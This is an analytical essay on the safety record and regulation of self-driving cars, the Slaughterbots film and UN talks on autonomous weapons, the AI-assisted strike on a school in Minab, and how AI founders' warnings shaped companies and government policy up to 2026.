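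That second assumption is open to doubt, since companies also learn from simulation and from tests with a human on board. The model also treats human driving as a fixed standard, although emergency braking is making ordinary cars safer. And nobody can check the 10 per cent threshold in advance. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was below the human one. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would cover that distance without a death only 5 per cent of the time. Waymo has only now driven about 275 million miles.

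The biggest gap in the calculation is that it ignores how the public might react. Cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would still kill a lot of people, which could turn the public against them. Suppose the technology would eventually save 20,000 lives a year. A backlash that delayed everything by one year would then lead to 20,000 more deaths, whereas five years of the early start in the example above would save only 1,000 lives. With no other benefit, starting early would be a mistake if it raised the chance of such a delay by more than 5 percentage points. But if it also made the cars improve a year sooner, it would be well worth the risk.

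So far, backlash has hurt companies more than the technology. Uber stopped testing for nine months after Herzberg's death in Tempe and sold its self-driving division in 2020, and Cruise no longer exists. But Waymo opened a paid service in Phoenix less than nine months after the crash and has kept growing. Its record also weakens the case for allowing driverless cars as soon as they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Waymo expanded gradually and now appears to be near the strictest standard that Kalra and Groves considered. However, a regulator who had demanded proof of this before allowing any driverless cars would never have got it.

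### Rules and information in late 2026

American regulators mostly let companies put automated cars on the road, then step in when something goes wrong. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had installed the fix, and that none had led to a collision. An inquiry is a roughly proportionate response to dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone.

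States differ in how much they require of driverless car companies. California requires permits, and since July 2026 its police have been able to cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas long required very little, but a law passed in 2025 makes companies get state authorisation. The law seems to suit Texans, who support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to Ardary (2026), in *Poll*.

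Federal rules on driver assistance became looser in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some less severe crashes in which a driver was using it. This will make it harder to learn about a technology that people already trust too much.

Mileage is the most useful missing figure. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but need not publish how far their cars have driven, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most systems. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. If NHTSA required every company to do so, it could publish injury crashes per million miles for each named system, next to the rate for human drivers on similar roads.

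For driver assistance, the crash rate should cover both the car and its driver, including when the driver was looking at a phone. Carmakers prefer to describe what a system can do with an attentive driver, which leaves out the lapses that killed people in the frontal crashes NHTSA examined. Buyers could use the combined rate to see how safe the system is for people like them and to compare it with a robotaxi. New systems with too few miles for a reliable rate could take an independent driving test, like the one Autoware.Universe failed.

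## Slaughterbots and the campaign against autonomous weapons

Unlike self-driving cars, which kill people when they malfunction, autonomous weapons are designed to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines them in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Whoever launches one probably won't know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones, because a pilot chooses the target, and software that recommends targets to an officer, because the officer orders the strike.

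A weapon can meet this definition without being intelligent. The Modern War Institute counts the Phalanx, an American gun that tracks and shoots down incoming missiles, among existing autonomous weapons, most of which are stationary and defensive. The ICRC can therefore say that autonomous weapons are already a reality, while activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in only a few places. Campaigners most fear a weapon that hunts people and is cheap enough to launch by the thousand.

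### The film

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came to the subject through a letter from campaigners. Russell (2022) recalls that it warned of robots without compassion that might shoot children playing with toy guns. He later put more weight on scale, arguing that once software makes the decision to kill, one person can launch as many weapons as they can buy, just as Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees.

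Russell told Crowder (2017) that officials did not understand this danger. A senior Pentagon official had seriously assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell wrote a one-page outline for a short film, and a production company turned it into a script. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for the film.

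*Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes, came out on 12 November 2017. The head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone. It recognises a face, dodges attempts to catch it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull of a dummy. Swarms of these drones later kill politicians from one party and students who have shared a political video. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says there is still time to prevent this. Campaigners showed the film that month at United Nations talks in Geneva, and according to *Drone Swarms* it had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

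The film's makers wanted a treaty. Russell did not want to ban all military AI, and told Crowder that a partial ban, perhaps only on weapons that target people, might still allow autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat. Unlike *The Day After*, the film offered a remedy, although few of those 70 million viewers could do much to bring about a treaty.

### The argument in IEEE Spectrum

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In December 2017 he responded to the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In an extract published by CNAS (2017), he calls the film "very much science fiction". He agreed that the basic technology existed but, according to Mind Matters (2018), rejected the assumptions that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that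 no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

Russell replied with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all of the Future of Life Institute. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their reply at length. On mass production, they pointed to the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 60-centimetre wingspan, already in production and sold with a launcher for several at once. In 2016 the US Air Force had also released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, which flew as a swarm. The Switchblade needed a radio link to its operator and the Perdix drones were unarmed, so neither was a slaughterbot. But Russell and his co-authors expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller, cheaper and independent of their operators.

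They have been mostly right about production. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the two sides have built millions of small attack drones, many from consumer parts. *Moving Targets* describes how camera drones and racing drones became precision weapons there. Autonomy has come more slowly. Choussat (2026), in *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, reports that fist-sized reconnaissance drones are already at the front, as are semi-autonomous weapons with software that can track people, such as the Russian V2U. But human pilots still fly most attack drones, and no government is known to have built drones as weapons of mass destruction.

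Russell told Crowder that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in less than two years. Nobody is known to have run such a programme, so the estimate is untested. According to Breaking Defense, Russell said in 2019 that a Swiss government agency had made some of these drones to test them, and that they worked. A sceptic quoted in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* thought it significant that three years after the film nobody seemed to be developing them publicly. Perhaps the drones were harder to build or less useful than the film implied. The war in Ukraine suggests another reason, that a piloted drone costing a few hundred dollars already did most of what armies wanted.

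Scharre argued that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. The reply cited the Blitz, when Britain had every reason to find a defence against German bombers, yet after 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective.

Defences against drones have done far better than that. Soldiers hang nets over roads and vehicles and jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Choussat says that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets, though some of those must simply break down. If one drone in four gets through and each costs $500, a hit costs about $2,000, which is very cheap for a guided weapon. Russell had said that a slaughterbot would need to be only 50 per cent reliable. At 25 per cent, an attacker needs twice as many, and the attack may still be worthwhile. The film's arms salesman was wrong to boast that nothing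 could stop his product, but drones remain a serious threat even when defences stop most of them. The soldiers who use these defences also expect to be attacked, while few schools or parliaments have nets over their windows.

Jamming also gives armies a reason to build drones that need no radio link. One way is to let the drone choose its own target. Another is to connect it to the pilot by a thin optical fibre, which keeps the pilot in charge, so jamming does not lead only to autonomy. According to European Security & Defence, fibre-guided drones have a range of 10 to 20 kilometres and can land and wait in ambush.

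Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, his last contribution to the debate, responded to reports that 13 homemade drones had attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He expected non-state groups to launch larger attacks, with more autonomy and eventually swarming, but doubted that terrorists would ever reach the scale of mass destruction. Russell and his co-authors thought they could. They calculated that Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion would probably buy millions of such weapons on a black market.

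So far the evidence fits Scharre's forecast better. In *The ungoverned sky*, Paterson and Khalil (2026) report that many armed groups have copied Islamic State's use of drones. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria set up its own drone factories, with 3D printers, and the Chin National Army in Myanmar fits commercial drones with protection against jamming. No known terrorist attack has come near the scale shown in the film. The $2 billion was also the entire income of a group that had to govern territory and fight a war.

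The closest real event to the film was an attack by a state. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks with false roofs and used them to damage or destroy dozens of military aircraft. Ukraine says the operation took a year and a half to prepare and that each drone had its own pilot. This fits Russell's 2017 remark that anyone using only a few dozen drones may as well have people fly them, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for tens of thousands.

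They also disagreed about whether a ban would work. Scharre argued that terrorists could already get the technology, so a treaty could not keep it from them. Russell replied that recipes for chemical weapons are also easy to find, but the Chemical Weapons Convention stops anyone from mass-producing the weapons, partly because chemical companies have to know who their large customers are. He argued that drone makers could also check who their large customers are.

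This is untested because there has been no ban. But the war has weakened Russell's comparison. Nerve gas has no peaceful use, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave armies with millions of legal piloted drones, and a software update might make many of them autonomous. Counting the drones would not show an inspector how they choose their targets. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver fears slaughterbots as much as Russell does, but wants governments to fund research on defences now so that they can produce anti-drone systems quickly when needed. This research would help whether or not a ban held.

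In an extract published by CNAS (2018), Scharre remarked that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree sharply about what will happen, because much depends on politics and institutions. The drone in *Slaughterbots* is convincing, but the plot depends on an unsupported assumption that no government, army or police force will respond effectively.

### What the public thinks

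Most people already opposed autonomous weapons before *Slaughterbots*. In 2013, a survey of 1,000 Americans for the political scientist Charli Carpenter found 55 per cent opposed. In December 2018, a year after the film, Ipsos found 61 per cent opposed across 26 countries. The surveys' samples and questions differ too much to show whether the film changed public opinion.

Campaigners also use such polls in a legal argument. The Martens Clause, which has been part of the laws of war since 1899, protects people through the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Campaigners argue that if the public abhors a weapon, it may already be illegal.

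Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, objected that the polls asked about these weapons without context. In 2016 he published two survey experiments in which groups of Americans considered autonomous weapons under different circumstances. People who read that other countries or non-state groups were developing the weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to do the same. People also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. There were many possible rivals. In an essay on the debate, Horowitz counted more than ninety militaries and non-state groups with drones, including almost a dozen with armed drones.

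*Slaughterbots* could work against the campaign. It shows unknown attackers killing people with drones, and similar information made Horowitz's respondents want such weapons for their own side. As with *The Day After*, the fear the film raises can also support an arms build-up.

Kevin Young and Carpenter asked in 2018 whether science fiction causes the public's opposition to autonomous weapons. They asked Americans which films with frightening armed machines they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons, and reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking about the weapons. People who had seen more of these films were more opposed, but the reminder weakened this link. Perhaps people give less weight to films like *The Terminator* when they notice they are thinking of them.

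The researchers could vary the reminder but not the years of film-watching, so the link may exist because people who choose such films already distrust armed machines. The result for the reminder is more reliable, and it gives campaigners little reason to keep referring to Hollywood films. Neither study tested *Slaughterbots*, which looks much more like a product launch than *The Terminator*.

### Thirteen years of talks

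Governments first discussed autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council. According to RCRC Conference (2022), the discussions have continued since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The talks were four years old when the film appeared. A group of government experts held its first meeting that November and agreed to keep talking. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, favoured a ban, while France and Germany wanted a milder declaration supporting human control. When the member states reviewed the convention in 2021, the ICRC called their decisions on autonomous weapons missed opportunities. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC asked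 for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the convention's member states responded by giving the experts ten days of meetings a year and asking them for a report in 2026.

The experts did make progress. In August 2026, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed their draft report, which set out points on which states' views had converged. Many states supported a treaty in two tiers that would ban the worst autonomous weapons and limit the rest. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says that the group adopted a heavily weakened report in September. (Løvold writes for a legal group that campaigns for a treaty.)

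The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

| When | What states would agree to do |
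|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

States adopted the last version. The experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement. Max Tegmark, who had co-written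 the reply to Scharre, said that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

In 2017 Russell thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not. His estimate was sound, since the experts' new mandate runs past that ten-year period.

In 2026, Russia and the United States understood autonomous weapons well enough to want to develop them without restrictions. Most of the public opposed the weapons and most governments wanted rules, but the few governments that objected had a veto, and another frightening film would not remove it. The case for more fear assumes that governments fail to act because they, or their voters, don't grasp the danger, which fits the official who talked about Skynet but not these two governments.

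Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines did so in 1997, after the CCW failed to ban them, and most countries joined. Without the main drone powers, such a treaty would at first bind mainly states that don't build these weapons. It might still stigmatize the weapons, as the landmine treaty stigmatized mines. But stigma can weaken when countries fear something else. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five of its European neighbours decided to leave the landmine treaty.

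### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours.

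The AI was part of Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software was to blame. Erfan's headline puts all the blame on AI, which goes further than the officials did. An old satellite image could have misled a human analyst too.

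Unlike slaughterbots, the missiles that hit the school in Minab flew where people had ordered them to go, as far as anyone has reported, so a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets would probably not have applied. The danger arose earlier, when the school ended up on a list of targets and nobody took it off. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. There had also been warnings from Gaza, where an investigation cited by Longreads found that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to pick out people to kill, with little human oversight.

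Russell's point about scale applies even when a human gives every order. Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If one target in a thousand is a mistake, an army that strikes 50 a day will hit a wrong one about every three weeks, and an army that strikes 1,000 a day will hit one every day. The faster pace also leaves less time to check each target, and automation complacency makes those checks less reliable.

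The film's vivid picture of the danger may have drawn attention away from the less dramatic danger of targeting software. The Geneva talks are about machines that select and attack targets, and a government can promise never to build one while its officers spend a few seconds approving each name on a computer's list. But the CCW regulates weapons, so its delegates would probably have concentrated on weapons without the film. Campaigners have also addressed targeting software. In November 2026 the head of Stop Killer Robots warned about AI "in the targeting cycle", and the toy guns in the letter to Russell were a warning about mistaken identity. A rule requiring "meaningful human control", which the ICRC wants, could cover cases like Minab if it gave the person in control enough time and information to refuse.

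Checking a recent photograph might have saved the school. That would have taken little effort and no new treaty, since the laws of war already forbid attacks on schools that are not in military use and require attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify a target. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the US command responsible for the region has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. That could help if the verification system uses newer images than the system it checks. If both rely on the same old records, their results will match, and the officer who gives the order will have even less reason to check a recent photograph.

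## Warnings from AI researchers and founders, 2010 to 2025

People who warn about AI in general have often built it themselves, unlike most campaigners against autonomous weapons. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the industry, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) called it a paradox that those "most worried about AI are among the most determined to create it". If warnings about AI's power draw people into building it, fear may increase the danger.

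### How fear helped to found three companies

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected superhuman AI, according to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who was already warning that such a machine might destroy humanity. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, making him the first major backer of their company, DeepMind.

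About two years later, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk, who wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis warned that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator and later co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that on 25 May he emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan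 Project for AI" in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. On 24 June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

Musk had agreed to Altman's plan before his birthday party that summer, so the popular story that OpenAI began with a quarrel at the party can't be right. In that quarrel, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. Metz and colleagues tell a version of the story, tracing OpenAI to a dinner a few weeks after the party.

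In the same June email, Altman suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the new lab was running. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, an article in the World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?* expressed hope that it would help cure "AI panic". Fear of DeepMind pushed up the lab's spending. Altman heard that DeepMind would try to hire OpenAI's researchers away, so the day after the launch he and his colleagues raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told them to offer recruits more.

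Dario Amodei, who led the work on the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI, thought a billion-dollar deal with Microsoft was making the lab too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and others tried to get the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. About 15 of them founded Anthropic in 2021. The company argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. The argument is reasonable, but any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use it.

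Altman has endorsed the idea that warnings about AI sped up its development. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, but the account of DeepMind's funding supports his claim about DeepMind.

### Would someone else have built it?

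It is hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. DeepMind might well have struggled to find another investor in 2010. McDowell (2026) reports a conversation at Stanford in which Hassabis recalled that the venture capitalists who heard his plan were "quite confused".

People who feared AI gave DeepMind a crucial introduction but little of its early funding. Fear does not seem to have motivated Thiel's investment. A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography says that he invested partly because the idea was so unfashionable, and stopped by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes his later view that talk of existential threats paves the way for global tyranny. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who was worried about AI, invested only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of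 the company, as he wrote in a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

By the end of 2012, large companies wanted AI researchers for ordinary commercial reasons. That year Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned themselves to Google for $44 million, after bids from Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu. Google later paid $650 million for DeepMind. The early warnings may have led to DeepMind being founded a few years sooner, but they can't explain why Google and Baidu were spending so much.

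OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted Google to rush out its own chatbot. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind both chatbots, in 2017, and the company already had a chatbot that it had withheld from the public. Without OpenAI, someone else would almost certainly have built powerful language models, perhaps a year or two later and in less of a rush.

Losing a year or two of preparation could matter a great deal, but it also matters whether worried founders built AI more carefully than others would have in their place. DeepMind's founders turned down a larger payout from Facebook because Google accepted their demands for a ban on military use and an independent ethics board. Altman's plan for OpenAI required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Anthropic finished a first version of its chatbot, Claude,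 in 2022 but kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Few of these safeguards survived competition. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but investors and employees got him reinstated within five days. The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, another review of Mallaby's book, describes the failure of "every governance experiment" of this kind. That description is too sweeping, since the founders also hired safety researchers whom a purely commercial lab might not have hired. Still, the record gives little support to the founders' belief that good intentions at the start would keep a company safe later.

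### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, which had paid for *Slaughterbots*, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. The signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, that month. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, but no major lab paused.

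The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second statement on 30 May. In a single sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had just left Google so he could speak freely, signed the statement with Bengio, more than 100 other professors and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

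Those three executives had not signed the call for a pause. They could easily endorse a statement that named a danger but no remedy, because it committed them to nothing. Research on fear appeals suggests that a warning needs to offer a response people believe in. The pause letter offered one, but only a handful of companies could carry it out, and each had reason to fear that the others would not pause.

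The six months after the letter did not test its warning either. GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, but the signatories were worried about its successors. The extinction statement is easier to assess, because a risk can deserve priority even if its probability is at the lower end of expert estimates, as long as something useful can be done about it.

### What governments did next

Within a year, governments had adopted several policies on the most capable models. All of them had earlier roots.

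| Policy | Already under way by March 2023 | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal of April 2021; member states' text on general-purpose AI, December 2022 | Safety duties for the largest general-purpose models, agreed December 2023 |
| US executive order on AI | White House blueprint on rights, October 2022; voluntary risk framework, January 2023 | October 2023: developers must report on training and safety tests of the largest models |
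| British summit and institute | Plans for a task force on large models | Bletchley Park summit and AI Safety Institute, November 2023 |

The letter had a visible effect in Europe. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two leading the work on the AI Act, wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns and called for a world summit on AI. But they were already writing rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT alone would have forced them to reconsider the draft. The final Act requires makers of all such models to document them. Makers of models above a threshold of computing power must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

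Britain changed course more abruptly. In March 2023 the government published a light-touch plan it called "pro-innovation". On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the three companies, and the official account mentioned existential threats. The extinction statement came out six days later, and Sunak announced the summit about a week after that. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. The timing suggests that the scientists and executives influenced the government, though private meetings may have done more than the public statement.

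The White House began working on AI before ChatGPT was released, and in July 2023 it obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that while at Camp David, the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which gave him more to worry about. As with Ronald Reagan and *The Day After*, it is impossible to say how much the film added to his concern.

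ChatGPT and GPT-4 also contributed to both the two statements and the policies by alarming researchers and officials at the same time. The statements' main effects were probably to make extinction a respectable subject for ministers and to shift part of the agenda towards the most capable models. They influenced officials more than voters, who hardly searched for "AI regulation" that year. Neither statement led any government to stop a model, and the new policies were cheap, since reporting a safety test costs little compared with training the model.

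### Distraction, favouritism and advertising

The warnings drew criticism from opposite sides. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev distinguish people who stress existential risk from "accelerationists", who want to unleash AI, and from critical scholars, who stress present harms.

Critical scholars argue that talk of extinction draws governments' attention away from people AI is already hurting. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says these people's troubles "dissolve into background noise against the rhetoric of existential risk". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise extreme positions of both kinds for "analytic weaknesses that undermine effective AI governance". They object that superintelligence is treated as more urgent than democratic governance or corporate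 accountability.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of such distraction among the public, but the complaint is mainly about governments, where the evidence is mixed. Biden's order also covered discrimination and workers' rights, though its firmest requirement for private companies applied to the largest models. Most of the EU's Act deals with present harms, such as biased hiring software. But the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Commission cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, so fear of extinction probably wasn't the reason.

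Accelerationists suspected that the warnings had a commercial motive. In a June 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, arguing that rules would protect them from start-ups. That October, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said some large companies were creating fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". Some of the accelerationists' opponents agreed. *AI Risks* (2023), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes the doomsaying as "boosted by a class of tech elite that has enormous power".

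Altman gave critics some grounds for suspecting that the warnings were a plot to obtain rules that favour large firms. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and licensing is a well-known barrier to newcomers. But when legislators wrote rules, large firms mostly fought them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety testing that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after winning amendments. The three firms' opposition is odd if the warnings were such a plot. It fits the simpler suspicion that executives like to sound responsible but dislike binding obligations.

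The remaining objection is that the warnings sell the product. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes, "It can be both alarmist and advertising." Serazio argues that investors will pay most for the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* similarly describes an industry used to large claims made "to raise profiles and woo credulous investors". Critics accused OpenAI of seeking hype over GPT-2 as early as 2019.

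The claim that these warnings are marketing may be true of some executives, but it is a poor fit for others who gave the same warning. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and most of the professors who signed had no chatbot to sell. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before there was a product. The warnings also seem to have failed as advertising to the public, since Pew found Americans much more worried about AI in 2023 than the year before, though investors may react differently.

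A speaker's motive is weak evidence of whether a claim is true. An oil company engineer who warns of a leak may want a bigger budget, and there may still be a leak. A commercial interest does justify giving less weight to the executives' word and more to evidence that outsiders can check, including safety test results.

### The reversal of 2024 and 2025

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most expensive models for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down, and would have made developers legally liable for certain disasters. The legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and so might give a false sense of security. He added that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

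Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Like Andreessen, he also warned that established companies might want safety rules for their own benefit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week and told it to leave bias and free speech aside. In December 2025, after Congress had declined to stop the states from regulating AI, Trump tried to do so by executive order, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts.

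Public concern in Pew's surveys hardly changed after 2023, so fading fear does not explain this. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the danger was real but objected to the bill's way of addressing it.

The reaction came from companies and investors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The hostility was partly to the warnings and partly to any regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz would probably have fought a costly bill on AI bias just as hard.

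The federal reversal, however, required an election. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, but few voters are likely to have chosen a president for that reason. A Democratic successor would probably have kept the order. The EU had no comparable change of power, and its rules for general-purpose models went ahead, as did California's weaker law, SB 53, in 2025. The American policy was also unusually easy to undo, because fear in 2023 had been enough to produce an executive order but not legislation from Congress. Any president can revoke an executive order, whereas repealing the EU's Act would take a new law.

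The policy changes of 2025 set back efforts to address both immediate and catastrophic harms from AI. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order removed the reporting rule for the largest models and the provisions on civil rights. Britain's AI institute received a new remit, which cut work on immediate harms more than work on catastrophic ones. In 2025, people worried about bias and people worried about extinction had the same opponents, though they had spent 2023 arguing over which risk should take priority.

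### Talking a race into existence

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had foreseen some of this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that the language of a race is dangerous even without an actual race, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. The AI Now Institute's summary of their argument also lists mutual suspicion and even cyberattacks or the targeting of AI researchers among the dangers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation.

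A simple game shows how words could have this effect. Suppose two countries can each develop AI carefully or race. If both are careful, each gets 10 points, but a careful country whose rival races gets nothing. The table gives invented payoffs for racing under different beliefs about AI. It also shows how confident a country must be that its rival will be careful before being careful is the better choice.

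| Belief about AI | Racing alone | Both race | Caution is better if the rival's chance of being careful is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing brings a modest lead | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| The winner dominates for good | 12 | 4 | Never |
| Racing risks losing control of AI | 2 | 1 | 11% |

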